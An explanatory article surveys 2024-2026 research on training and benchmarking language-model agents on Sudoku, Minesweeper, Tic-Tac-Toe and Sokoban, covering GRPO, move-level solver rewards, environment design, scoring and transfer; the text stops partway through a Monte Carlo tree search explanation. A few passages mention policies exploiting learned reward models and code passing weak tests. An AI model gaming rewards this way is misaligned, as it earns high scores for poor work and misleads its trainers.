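# Training and testing language-model agents on Sudoku, Minesweeper and Tic-Tac-Toe, and whether the gains carry over to general reasoning

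## Why games with checkable moves are used for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that acts over several turns and sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. Researchers test and train such agents on small games, such as Sudoku, Minesweeper, Sokoban and Tic-Tac-Toe, because a program can check both whether a puzzle was solved and whether each move was good. Using a large language model to solve Sudokus has little practical value, so researchers mainly want to know whether practice on these games also makes the model better at mathematics, science questions, or multi-step tasks such as finding a particular product on a shopping site. The evidence on this is uneven and recent, most of it from 2025 and 2026.

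### Agents, episodes and rewards

In Minesweeper, for example, the game program holds the full state of the board, including the mines. The agent receives only an observation, which is a text drawing of the grid with dots for covered cells. It writes a response that often includes long reasoning and ends with one move in a fixed format. A few lines of code extract the move, the game program carries it out, and the agent receives an updated drawing. An episode is one complete game, from the starting position to a win, a loss, a draw or the move limit. Many papers call the record of an episode a trajectory.

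The move is the agent's action, although some papers define "action" differently. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) counts the whole response as the action, including the reasoning. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the response from the move, and their program checks only the move. The policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every response it might write, given what the agent has seen, and training changes those probabilities.

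In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, each attempt earns a score (the reward), and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward is verifiable when a program computes it from fixed rules, with no human or second model as judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as fields where this works. If a second model assigns the scores instead, the model being trained may, as training goes on, find shortcuts that earn high scores for poor answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, contrasts this risk with the rule-based rewards its team used. Programs can also reward wrong answers when the test is weaker than the task, since code may pass its unit tests and still be wrong. Checking a completed Sudoku grid avoids this problem because the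 rules fully define a correct solution.

Much of this work uses a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model plays one Sudoku four times and solves it once, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The group's average is 0.25, and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.433. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the spread:

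- the successful play gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73;
- each failed play gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

The update then raises the probability of everything the model wrote in the successful play and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the three failures. The method saves a good deal of computing because it doesn't need a second network to estimate how promising a position is. But if all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that puzzle. Because the method works only by comparing attempts, its users tend to draw many per problem, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

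### The four games

Tic-Tac-Toe is a two-player game on a three-by-three grid. The players take turns placing X's and O's, and the first to fill a row, column or diagonal with their own mark wins. If the grid fills up and nobody has won, the game is a draw. A good player has to work out the other player's reply before moving, so researchers use the game to test planning against an opponent.

A Sudoku is a nine-by-nine grid with some digits already in place. The player fills in the rest so that each row, each column and each of the nine three-by-three boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. The puzzle involves no hidden information or chance, so it tests deduction from constraints.

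Minesweeper hides mines under a grid of covered cells. Uncovering a safe cell shows how many of its neighbours hold mines, uncovering a mine loses the game, and the player wins by uncovering every safe cell. Sometimes the player can work out which cells are safe, and sometimes they can only estimate the odds, so the game tests inference under uncertainty. Luck also limits how often even a careful player can win. In the revised version of their paper, Yuan and colleagues had a program play five-by-five boards with five mines, always choosing the safest option, and it won 78.6% of them.

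In Sokoban the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked squares. *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (2026) explains that the player can't pull boxes and so has to think several moves ahead. A box pushed into the wrong corner stays there for good. A legal move that looks like progress can therefore lose the puzzle, so the game tests planning with irreversible moves. People make such mistakes too. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 114 levels of six other puzzle games, two of which have dead ends that the player isn't told about. In one of these, a puzzle about unscrewing bolts, the human player reached a provably lost board in 52 of 69 attempts at a level.

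In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, Yuan and colleagues trained models on Tic-Tac-Toe, Sudoku and Minesweeper. In the revised version, they replaced Tic-Tac-Toe with Sokoban, so results reported under the same title may come from different sets of games.

Each game also tests more than the ability it is matched with. Minesweeper involves plenty of plain deduction, and any game in text tests whether the model can read a grid and keep to a format. The instructions for the first version's Tic-Tac-Toe include a warning that a badly formatted reply loses the game at once. Strong models make formatting errors too. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models 50 large mazes each in October 2026. Each model returned 16 to 18 malformed grids, almost always because a row had 29 characters instead of 30.

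### Checking the result and checking the move

An agent receives an outcome reward once, at the end of the episode, based on whether it succeeded. It receives a move-level reward, which papers also call a process, turn-level or action-level reward, after every move.

Checking every move can show which ones were wrong, while a single reward at the end of the game cannot. Take a Sudoku with 40 blanks, the setting in the revised version of Yuan and colleagues' paper. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model picks the right digit 95% of the time, that its choices are independent and that it cannot take back a wrong digit. It then solves the puzzle with probability 0.95 to the power of 40, about 13%. In the other 87% of episodes, all 40 moves receive the same outcome reward of 0, though on average only two or three of them were wrong. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) makes the same point about agents in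 general, that identical credit for every step cannot separate useful actions from redundant or mistaken ones. This is called the credit-assignment problem.

A program can check whether a move is legal using only the rules. Judging whether the move is good requires the ability to play the game, and solvers exist for these games that can find the best moves from any position.

Most other tasks have no such solver. In a mathematical argument, for example, it is hard to define a single step and to judge whether a step is right before the argument is complete. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces how the DeepSeek-R1 project developed, both difficulties led the team to give up on rewards for single steps. The team also found that a policy learns to exploit any model that judges its steps. The remaining ways to score steps take a lot of labor or computation.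 *Stop Summation* (2025) describes two of them. People can label each step by hand, or a computer can finish the solution many times from each intermediate point and count how often it comes out right. A game solver requires neither, but it works only for its own game. *Lean4AgenticRL* describes the solver-based checks published so far as task-specific and tied to controlled environments. That limit is hard to escape because the checks are reliable only where their fixed rules apply.

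### The case for games

One advantage of these games is the supply of new problems. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train agents on Sokoban, Minesweeper and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour in *CAST*. They generate the boards with a program, reduce each one to a standard form to detect duplicates, keep the test boards out of the training set, and use a solver to check that every board has a solution. A published mathematics exam may not be new to a model, because the model may have been trained on web pages that contain the questions and answers. The supply of new problems is limited for the smallest games, since Tic-Tac-Toe has fewer than 6,000 reachable positions and a five-by-five Minesweeper board with five mines has 53,130 possible layouts.

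Researchers can adjust the difficulty of these games, which helps in two ways. Estermann, Lanzendörfer and colleagues observe in *PUZZLES*, a 2024 benchmark, that one can train an agent on small puzzles and test it on larger ones to find out whether it has learned a method or only the cases it saw. Harder settings also keep a test informative as models improve. In the CAST experiments, for example, Claude Opus 4.6, a strong commercial model of early 2026, solved 82.5% of Sokoban boards at the ordinary levels and 51.5% at the harder ones.

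Scoring is exact and takes almost no time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that querying their solvers took up 0.0073% of each training step. Generating the model's text takes nearly all the time in an episode.

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also argues that simple games make experiments easier to control. Training on realistic tasks such as web browsing depends on what the model already knows and on a lot of task-specific engineering, so a change in the score can have many causes. There are fewer possible causes when the task is moving around a grid in four directions.

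### The case against

Ordinary programs already solve these games. In the revised version of Yuan and colleagues' paper, the solvers that check the moves complete every Sokoban and Sudoku board when run on their own. Davis and colleagues trained a specialised network that solved 99.999% of 422,786 very hard Sudokus with only 800,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a tiny number compared with language models. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model from 2026, solved 68% of a sample of 50 from the same collection, at an average cost of $1.42 a puzzle. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, who train language models on games, acknowledge that efficient solvers exist and present the games as a step towards reliable general agents. Training a language model on Sudoku is therefore worthwhile only if the gains carry over to other tasks, or if researchers learn from it how to train agents on those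 tasks.

Solvers also complicate the testing of agents that can write code. Zhang and colleagues ran their puzzles once with mouse and keyboard actions only and once with programming allowed. With programming, GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, used only 8.5% of its steps to look at the screen or act on it. In the rest, it did things like copy the board into a program and search for a solution there. It completed 88.3% of objectives, up from 71.1% without programming. The higher score is a fair result for an agent with tools, but it measures programming at least as much as planning.

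Another concern is that models may already have learned these games from the web, which is full of rules, worked examples and strategy guides for Sudoku, Minesweeper and Tic-Tac-Toe. A model given new boards cannot recall the answers, but it can still recall methods. Familiarity probably varies by game. Wang, Wang and colleagues suspect that Sokoban is rather rare in training text. One remedy is to withhold some of the rules, as in *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026), so that the agent has to discover them by playing.

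Another drawback is that these games are narrow. Their rules are complete, success is unambiguous, and in the first version of Yuan and colleagues' paper, the Sudoku and Tic-Tac-Toe instructions state that the agent will be given a list of all its legal moves. An agent handling a customer's vague complaint has none of these advantages. Yuan and colleagues name the dependence on a reliable solver as the main limitation of their method. Simple games may also reward play without reasoning. In the RAGEN experiments, models instructed to reason before each move often went back to naming a move directly when reasoning earned no extra reward. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the games being simple enough for shallow strategies to work.

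### Near and far transfer

Transfer is an improvement or decline in performance on tasks outside the training. It is near when the new task resembles the training game and far when it does not. For a model trained on small Sokoban rooms, larger rooms test near transfer and algebra tests far transfer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish harder levels of the same game from a different domain.

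Yuan and colleagues measure far transfer with widely used benchmarks. The usual measure on the question-and-answer tests is pass@1, the share of questions a model answers correctly in a single attempt, often averaged over repeated runs.

| Benchmark | Content |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school arithmetic word problems |
| MATH-500 | 500 problems from school mathematics competitions |
| AIME | A US invitational mathematics exam with 30 problems a year and whole-number answers |
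| GPQA-Diamond | 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry |
| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | 23 varied reasoning tasks on which earlier language models fell short of average human raters |
| MMLU-Pro | About 12,000 multiple-choice questions across 14 subjects, with up to ten options each |
| ALFWorld | Household chores in a text-only world, such as heating or cleaning an object |
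| WebShop | A simulated online shop where the agent must buy an item that fits a written request, with partial marks |

Only ALFWorld and WebShop involve acting over several turns, as the games do, but neither has a board or a best move that a solver can compute.

### From PUZZLES to language-model agents

*PUZZLES* (Estermann et al., 2024) contains 40 logic puzzles from Simon Tatham's collection, including Sudoku and Minesweeper. The agents tested on it were neural networks, not language models. They began with no knowledge of any game and learned from a reward at the end of each episode. On small boards at easy settings, DreamerV3, one of the strongest algorithms, solved 62.7% of the puzzles it was given, and several others did worse than random play. No algorithm solved Sudoku or four of the other puzzles, while a human expert solved all 40. The agents probably failed at Sudoku because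 an untrained agent almost never completes a grid by chance, and so almost never receives a reward.

A language model has an advantage at the start because it can read the rules. *RAGEN*, from April 2025, was an early attempt to train one over many turns. Wang, Wang and colleagues used four environments: a choice between two gambling machines, Sokoban, the slippery grid game Frozen Lake, and WebShop. For the three small games, they trained a model with half a billion parameters. In each round, it played 16 times from each of eight starting positions, for up to five turns. Under the basic recipe, scores on the gambling task and Sokoban rose at first and then collapsed. The model's reasoning had shrunk to a few stock phrases, a failure they named the "Echo Trap".

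In some runs, the spread of rewards within groups fell well before the scores did. This fits how GRPO works, since a group whose rewards are all the same gives no training signal. Training only on the starting positions whose results varied most delayed the collapse and in one setting prevented it. Wang, Wang and colleagues also concluded that rewarding only success does little to bring out reasoning, and called for more fine-grained rewards.

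Yuan and colleagues in May 2026 and the CAST team in July took those finer rewards from game solvers. By then the best commercial models were improving fast on hard puzzles. In April 2026, Davis and colleagues tested three of them on 200 very hard Sudokus each, and none solved any. In October, three newer models solved between 44% and 68% of 50. On *LongPuzzleBench*, GPT-6 Astra completed 91.7% of the objectives using only mouse and keyboard, although seven of the ten general-purpose agents completed nothing above medium difficulty. The training studies work at a smaller scale. Yuan and colleagues use Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, and ordinary boards are hard enough for a model of that size. In the revised version's tests, it solved 5.2% of the Sokoban boards and none of the Sudokus before training.

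## How a puzzle becomes an agent environment, and what the scores measure

Before training, Qwen3-4B solved 3.91% of the Sudokus in the first version of the paper by Yuan and colleagues and none in the revised version, though the puzzles had 40 blanks in both. Harder puzzles may explain some of the difference. But the rules set by the program that runs the game, called the environment, can affect a score as much as the puzzle does.

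### One turn of Sudoku

In the first version, the environment prints the Sudoku as a text grid with labelled rows and columns, a dot for each empty cell and bars between the boxes. The top three rows of such a grid might look like this:

```
     C1 C2 C3   C4 C5 C6   C7 C8 C9
R1    5  3  . |  .  7  8 |  9  1  2
R2    6  .  2 |  1  9  . |  3  4  8
R3    .  9  8 |  3  .  2 |  5  6  7
```

The prompt gives the rules of Sudoku and some instructions, followed by the grid. The model must choose exactly one move and write it between two answer tags as a row, a column and a digit. It first writes out its reasoning, for example that row 1 lacks a 4 and a 6 and the top-left box already has a 6, so the empty cell in column 3 must be a 4. The response then ends with fill(1,3,4) between the tags.

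The environment reads the three numbers, writes the digit into the grid and shows the new board in the next prompt. Its first row is now:

```
R1    5  3  4 |  .  7  8 |  9  1  2
```

A perfect player repeats this 40 times.

Now suppose the model had put the 4 in column 4 of that row instead. Neither the row nor the top-middle box contains another 4, so the move breaks no rule if there is none further down the column. It still ruins the puzzle, because the row's cell in column 3 now needs a 6 and its box already has one. In the first version, Yuan and colleagues compare each digit with the finished solution, which exposes the mistake at once. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026), like Yuan and colleagues' paper, describes its method as checking each step, but its check is weaker. After each move, a program tests the board against the rules and reports any violation, such as a duplicate number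 in a row. It would accept the misplaced 4 and report an error only later, when a duplicate appeared.

### Choices that change the score

The first version's Sudoku instructions say the model will get a list of its legal moves. Forty blanks and nine digits make 360 conceivable moves. If the list omits those that clash with a row, column or box, it solves part of the puzzle for the model. In the grid above, row 1, column 3 would be listed with only one digit, and a model could make progress just by looking for cells listed once. The revised version's prompt lists the blank cells, so the model doesn't have to search the grid for dots but still has to deduce the digits. In the CAST experiments, Wang, Zhang and colleagues give similar help with perception by including each object's coordinates along with the drawing in their Sokoban prompt, so the model doesn't have to count columns.

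Environments also differ in how much history they show the agent. The CAST agent sees every earlier board and its own earlier reasoning, while the agent in the revised version of Yuan and colleagues' paper sees only the current board. In Sudoku and Minesweeper, the current board contains everything a player needs to know. But a Sokoban plan can run to a dozen moves, and an agent without history has to work it out again every turn. Including history makes the prompt longer each turn and keeps old reasoning errors in it.

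Penalties for badly formatted replies vary even within one paper. In the first version, such a reply immediately loses a game of Tic-Tac-Toe or Minesweeper, whereas the Sudoku prompt mentions only "penalties". Immediate loss is harsh in a long game, since a model that garbles 2% of its replies would get through 40 moves without an error only 45% of the time, however well it reasoned. According to the appendix of the CAST paper, an unreadable or illegal move leaves the board unchanged, uses up one turn and prompts a short correction. But the main text lists an illegal move among the events that end an episode. The appendix is more detailed, so it is more likely to describe what the code does.

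In the revised version of their paper, Yuan and colleagues allow 36 moves for Sokoban, 100 for Sudoku and 25 for Minesweeper. The first version doesn't state a move limit for its games. The Minesweeper limit is just enough to uncover all 20 safe cells and flag all five mines once. The flag command also removes a flag that is already there, so a model that keeps placing and removing a flag can run out of moves without uncovering a mine. The Sudoku limit leaves 60 moves to spare.

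Hitting a mine ends a Minesweeper episode in every environment, but designers choose different rules for ending other episodes. The CAST environment stops a Sokoban game when it detects that a box is permanently stuck. Waugh lets the agent reset the puzzle and continue until the agent succeeds or gives up.

In Tic-Tac-Toe, the opponent is part of the environment. In the first version, the model trained against a mixture of random players and players using Monte Carlo tree search, which judges moves by simulating many continuations. Yuan and colleagues tested it only against a strong search opponent. Perfect play against such an opponent leads to a draw, while a mediocre player can beat a random one most of the time. A Tic-Tac-Toe win rate therefore means little unless the paper names the opponent.

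Scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026) test models on six well-known video games in *lmgame-Bench*, including Sokoban, Tetris and the number puzzle 2048. Their 2025 preprint, *LMGAME-BENCH*, reports that even carefully tuned prompts gave noticeably different scores. They used a program to search for a better prompt for each game, which reduced the variation in scores on 2048 by 34% to 64%.

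### Making boards and keeping some for the test

The CAST generator makes a Sokoban puzzle by playing backwards from a solved position, which guarantees a solution. For Minesweeper, it places mines at random outside a three-by-three safe area, then uncovers the center cell of that area before the agent's first move. For Rush Hour, it generates random boards and keeps those whose shortest solution has the desired length.

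If a program checks each digit against a Sudoku's solution, the puzzle must have exactly one solution. Otherwise, the program would mark some good moves as wrong. To check for uniqueness, a solver finds one solution and then searches for a second. In the first version, Yuan and colleagues use only puzzles with a unique solution, and Waugh verified that all 62,231 puzzles in his collection have only one.

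Keeping the test boards out of training is hard. Wang, Zhang and colleagues detect duplicates with a fingerprint of each starting board. In Sudoku, a simple fingerprint would miss copies with relabelled digits. Swapping every 3 with every 7, for example, makes a puzzle that looks different but requires exactly the same deductions. Tic-Tac-Toe always begins from the same empty grid, so there are no starting boards to set aside for testing. Small Minesweeper boards repeat by chance. The first version trained for 100 updates with 128 games each. If the program drew layouts at random, those 12,800 games covered about a fifth of the 53,130 possible layouts. This probably does little harm, because a covered board looks the same whatever lies under it.

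### Success rate, completion rate and average return

The success rate counts only fully solved boards. The completion rate gives credit for every cell correctly filled or safely uncovered. Average return is the usual measure for two-player games, normally with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The two versions of Yuan and colleagues' paper report these results for Qwen3-4B before training:

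| Measure | First version (May 2026) | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, success rate | 3.91% | 0% |
| Sudoku, completion rate | 63.24% | 4.10% |
| Minesweeper, success rate | 0.78% | 0.2% |
| Minesweeper, completion rate | 73.71% | 71.04% |
| Tic-Tac-Toe, average return | −0.31 moving first, −0.35 moving second | not used |
| Sokoban, success rate | not used | 5.2% |

In the revised version, the model clears 71.04% of the safe Minesweeper cells, about 14 of 20, but wins only about 0.2% of its games. It clears far more cells than a player who uncovers them at random, who would find only 3.3 safe cells on average before hitting a mine. But the remaining cells are the hardest. With six safe cells and five mines still covered, blind guessing would finish the board once in 462 attempts, or about 0.2% of the time. This matches the model's success rate, though partly by coincidence, since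 14 cells is only an average over many boards. The completion rate shows that the model can make many sound moves, even though its success rate shows that it rarely makes enough of them to win.

Neither measure is always suitable. A success rate near zero cannot distinguish a weak model from a hopeless one, and it rests on very few games. In the first version of their paper, Yuan and colleagues describe three test runs of 100 games each. The untrained model's 0.78% success rate in Minesweeper cannot be an average over 300 games, because each win would add a third of a percentage point. The figure does fit three wins in 384 games, with zero, one and two wins in three runs of 128, which would also give exactly the spread they report.

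Completion rates give more information, but they depend on what counts as a correct cell. A Sudoku with 40 blanks has 41 printed digits, which make up 50.6% of the grid. The revised version's 4.10% therefore cannot include them, and amounts to between one and two correct digits per puzzle. The first version defines the measure as the share of correctly filled cells but doesn't specify whether printed digits count. Its 63.24% means the model filled about 10 of the 40 blanks correctly if they do, and about 25 if they don't. Either way, the model did far better than in the revised version, so a change in counting cannot explain the whole drop.

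Yuan and colleagues do not explain it either. The lists in the prompt, the visible history and the move budget may all have contributed. Minesweeper completion hardly changed between the versions, so the cause probably lies in the Sudoku environment rather than the model. The rule for ending a game can by itself produce a gap this large. Suppose a model picks the right digit 63% of the time. If the game continues until every blank is filled, the model completes 63% of the blanks. If the first wrong digit ends the game, it places only 1.7 correct digits on average, or 4.3% of the blanks. The revised version allows a generous 100 moves, which suggests that it does not stop at the first error, so this example shows only how sensitive the completion score is to such rules.

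Sokoban has no good completion rate. The *lmgame-Bench* preprint points out that a player may have to move a box off a target again before solving the puzzle, so the number of boxes in place is a poor measure of progress.

Average return, like success rate, does not separate the causes of failure. If the search opponent never loses, a return of −0.31 means the model lost about 31 games in 100 and drew the rest. Some of those losses may come from bad moves and others from badly formatted replies.

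### Why a ceiling must be measured

No player can win every game of Minesweeper, though the first version's table of results gives 100% as the optimal success rate and calls it a theoretical upper bound. Sometimes two covered cells remain, one of them hides a mine, and the numbers on the board don't show which. Even the best player then wins only half the time. The first move can also be a gamble. With five mines under 25 cells, it hits a mine 20% of the time unless the environment makes that move safe.

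In the revised version, Yuan and colleagues replaced this figure with the 78.6% of boards that their solver won. The change matters little for a model that wins 0.2% of boards, but a model that wins 70% would seem to have 30 points left to gain under the first version's ceiling and fewer than nine under the measured one. Perfect play may win a few more boards than the solver did, because the solver always takes the safest cell, and a slightly riskier one can sometimes reveal more useful information.

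The best possible score differs between environments. The CAST boards are six-by-six grids with seven mines, and the agent starts with a safe area already uncovered. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did not remove boards that require a guess, and their results table does not include the solver's score. The best model they tested won 64.6% of these boards, but the table does not show how close that is to perfect play.

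The set-up also makes it risky to compare scores across papers. An untrained Qwen3 model with four billion parameters won 4.5% of the ordinary Minesweeper boards in the CAST experiments. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) gave a similar model the rules and its own environment to play in, and the model won 26%. With the two versions of Yuan and colleagues' paper, that makes four success rates between 0.2% and 26% for models of the same size and family playing versions of Minesweeper. Sokoban scores also vary widely, with 5.2% in the revised version of Yuan and colleagues' paper and 44.3% in the CAST experiments.

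### How well models play without training on the games

The CAST paper, from July 2026, also tests six commercial models, with the same prompts as the small model and no special training. Each pair of success rates below lists ordinary boards first and harder ones second.

| Model | Rush Hour | Minesweeper | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.9% / 63.6% | 38.1% / 23.0% | 64.0% / 33.3% |
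| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.0% / 88.9% | 50.8% / 18.8% | 77.5% / 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.9% / 42.3% | 34.4% / 22.8% | 60.0% / 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4% / 59.1% | 47.3% / 29.4% | 71.9% / 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.1% / 81.4% | 57.6% / 42.5% | 79.5% / 47.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.6% / 85.3% | 64.6% / 55.3% | 82.5% / 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 1.1% / 0.5% | 4.5% / 0.4% | 44.3% / 16.8% |

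The newest models in the table date from February 2026. The models' ranking depends on the game. Gemini 2.5 Pro does better than Claude Opus 4.6 on the harder Rush Hour boards but has the lowest score of the six commercial models on the harder Minesweeper boards. The increase in difficulty is modest, from two boxes to three in Sokoban and from seven mines to ten in Minesweeper, with slightly larger boards in both games. Even so, every commercial model scores about 30 percentage points lower on the harder Sokoban boards.

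*Pencil Puzzle Bench*, from March 2026, shows how much a model's score depends on whether it can check its work. Waugh first tested 51 models on 300 puzzles of 20 kinds, asking for the complete solution in a single reply. In a second test, on fewer puzzles, the model acted as an agent that could make moves, check which rules the board broke, and start again. On the same 84 puzzles, GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting solved 20.2% in a single reply and 56.0% as an agent. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning rose from almost 0% to 30.0% on a set of 30. Half of all agent runs took 29 turns or fewer, but the longest took 1,221 turns and 14.3 hours.

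These agent scores measure both deduction and trial and error, because the checker flags the model's errors. They also depend on server reliability. At the highest effort setting, 35% of the single-reply requests to GPT-5.2 failed before the model returned anything, apparently because of a time limit. Waugh ran each test once, and for most models the agent test covered only 30 puzzles from four of the 20 kinds.

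Hu and colleagues built aids that a tester can switch on and off to find out which ability holds a model back. The perception module replaces the screenshot with a text list of the objects on the board. The memory module supplies recent moves and written lessons from them. The reasoning setting lets the model think at length before it moves. In the 2025 preprint, 60% of runs without these aids beat random play, not counting models that cannot read images. With the aids, 86.7% of runs did.

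On Sokoban, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 1.3 without aids, 1.3 with memory, 5.3 with perception and 5.3 with both. Its difficulty perceiving the board had therefore masked much of its ability to plan. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored zero in all four conditions, so poor perception was not its only problem. In 2048, the memory module raised GPT-4o's score from 70.4 to 107.0, only slightly above the 100.4 that random play scores. The lessons in the memory module came from another model, o3, so part of any gain is due to o3. All these models date from May 2025 or earlier.

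The preprint also compares the games with 20 other benchmarks. Models that ranked high on Sokoban also tended to rank high in mathematics and programming. This suggests a link between these skills, but the comparison covers only eight models, and a generally stronger model will do better on most tests.

### What counts as a hard Sudoku

Sudoku scores are hard to interpret without knowing where the puzzles came from. In March 2026 the best model in Waugh's tests solved five of the 15 Sudokus (33.3%). The number of blanks is a poor guide to difficulty. Across all his puzzle kinds, the number of moves in the solution explained only 9% of the variation in how often models succeeded, while how far a standard compression program could shrink the list of moves explained 39%. Models apparently find solutions full of repeated patterns more easily than solutions where every move is different.

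Two other collections are harder. Sudoku-Bench, from 2025, contains 100 puzzles with additional or altered rules, and Waugh describes it as a test of creative insight. Sudoku-Extreme keeps the ordinary rules but requires a lot of guessing ahead and backtracking. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading language models of the time solved none of its puzzles. The paper's own specialised network, with only 27 million parameters, came close to perfect accuracy on the full version of the collection.

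The language models' score of zero is out of date, because GPT-6 Astra solved 68% of the very hard Sudokus that Davis and colleagues gave it in October 2026.

### When the model may write a solver

The scores from CAST and *Pencil Puzzle Bench* come from models that could not run programs. The CAST agent can only name its next move, and the tools in Waugh's tests let a model play, check, draw and reset the board. If a model may also run code, it can write a Sudoku solver in a few dozen lines. The solver tries a digit in an empty cell, moves on to the next cell, and goes back when no digit fits. A model that can write this program no longer needs to get 40 deductions right in a row, and a very hard puzzle takes it little more effort than an easy one.

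The model still needs a different set of skills to copy the board into the program without a mistake, express the rules correctly in code, and enter the answer in the right format. The code for a famous puzzle may be familiar, since the web contains many Sudoku solvers. Translating new rules into a program is a serious test of understanding. In Minesweeper, a program can calculate the exact odds but has no access to what is under the cells, so the highest achievable score stays the same.

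GPT-5.6 Sol's higher score with programming on *LongPuzzleBench* is therefore weak evidence of how well it deduces or plans in text. Researchers who allowed code in a training study would likewise have to consider whether their model had learned to reason about the board or to write search programs.

### Familiarity and reasoning

Researchers usually use "contamination" to mean memorised answers, not general knowledge of the game. Hu and colleagues found signs of it in *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom game whose dialogue fans have transcribed and posted online. Models whose output was closer to the transcripts tended to score higher. This connection disappeared when they disguised the names, paraphrased the text and required explicit reasoning. They consider memorised answers negligible in Sokoban, Tetris and 2048 because these games have so many possible positions.

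*Pencil Puzzle Bench* suggests that knowing a game's rules and standard tricks does not guarantee playing it well. Sudoku is one of the puzzles that appear most often in models' training data, yet the best model solved only a third of the Sudokus. The same model solved every puzzle in Norinori, a much less famous game about shading pairs of cells. This is rough evidence, since there were only 15 puzzles of each kind and the Sudokus may have been harder.

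Another approach is to change the game. *TTT-Bench* (Mishra, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 412 questions about ordinary Tic-Tac-Toe and three new variants. One variant joins two grids along a shared column. In another, players mark the corners of two adjacent cubes, and a player wins by marking all four corners of one face. In the third, a player wins by forming a small square with four marks on a grid of 25 points. Each question describes a position and asks for the best next move, so it tests a single decision rather than a whole game.

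A program generates the Tic-Tac-Toe positions and finds the correct moves by checking three rules in order. If the player can win immediately, the winning moves are correct. If not, but the opponent threatens to win, the player must block. If neither side can win on its next move, the correct move creates two threats at once, since the opponent can block only one. When several moves are equally good, the program accepts any of them.

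In June 2025, two leading reasoning models had the following scores, based on one answer per question:

| Game | o3-mini (medium effort) | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Tic-Tac-Toe | 79.6% | 88.9% |
| Two joined grids | 83.0% | 72.0% |
| Two cubes | 52.2% | 58.9% |
| Squares | 75.0% | 75.8% |

Both models score about 80% on the AIME and 97% on MATH-500. Mishra and colleagues conclude that skill in hard mathematics does not ensure skill in simple games. DeepSeek-R1 did best on the game that everyone knows, which would also fit the idea that familiarity helps, but o3-mini did slightly better on the joined grids than on the ordinary one. The new games also have more points to choose from, and the shape of the cubes is hard to follow in text. The test therefore cannot show whether a lower score on an unfamiliar game reflects difficulty or novelty.

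Wang, Wu and Xu kept the boards unchanged but withheld the rules. They told their agent, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, only which actions were available in Minesweeper, Sokoban and the grid game Frozen Lake. After each episode, the agent wrote down its guess at the rules and advice for the next game, and training on the results improved the model itself. It eventually won 54% of its Minesweeper games, about twice the share won by an untrained model that was given the rules from the start.

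When the researchers trained the agent without letting it write down any rules, its success rate stayed low. This suggests that the model had not recognised Minesweeper and remembered how it works, since it should then have managed without the notes.

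## How search, constraint solving and probability supply the reward

Wang and colleagues point out in the CAST paper that a model in training reaches many positions that no expert would get into, so a collection of expert games offers little guidance there. An oracle, a program that works out the best moves from any position in a game, provides this guidance. The moves it ranks equally best form the oracle action set, and the reward for a move depends on whether it is in that set.

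In the first version of their paper, Yuan and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a move in the set and 0 for any other move. In the revised version, they give +1 for a move in the set, 0 for any other legal move, and −1 for an illegal or unreadable move. The oracle receives only the position and the move, not the model's reasoning, so a guessed move can earn as much as one the model worked out.

### Searching ahead in Tic-Tac-Toe

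Minimax, the exact method for two-player games, plays out every possible continuation. It scores each finished game as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, then works backwards. On the player's own turn, a position is worth as much as the best available move. On the opponent's turn, it is worth as much as the reply that hurts the player most. In this position, O moves next:

```
X . .
. O .
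. . X
```

Minimax scores both free corners −1. If O takes one, it threatens to complete a diagonal, so X has to block in the opposite corner. That block gives X three corners and two threats at once, and O can stop only one. Each of the four edge cells leads to a draw with correct play and scores 0, so the oracle action set contains the four edges.

Monte Carlo tree search estimates these scores instead of calculating them. It plays many simulated games from the position and records the average result of each move. It also uses those averages to decide what to try next. A common rule picks the move with the highest value of

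average result + c × √(ln N / n),

where N is the number of simulations so far from this position, n is the number that began with this move, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves that the search has rarely tried, so it doesn't give up on a move after a few unlucky games. The program stores the positions it has visited in a growing tree and applies the same rule to the opponent's replies, from the opponent's point of view. Beyond the edge of the tree, it often finishes the game with random moves.

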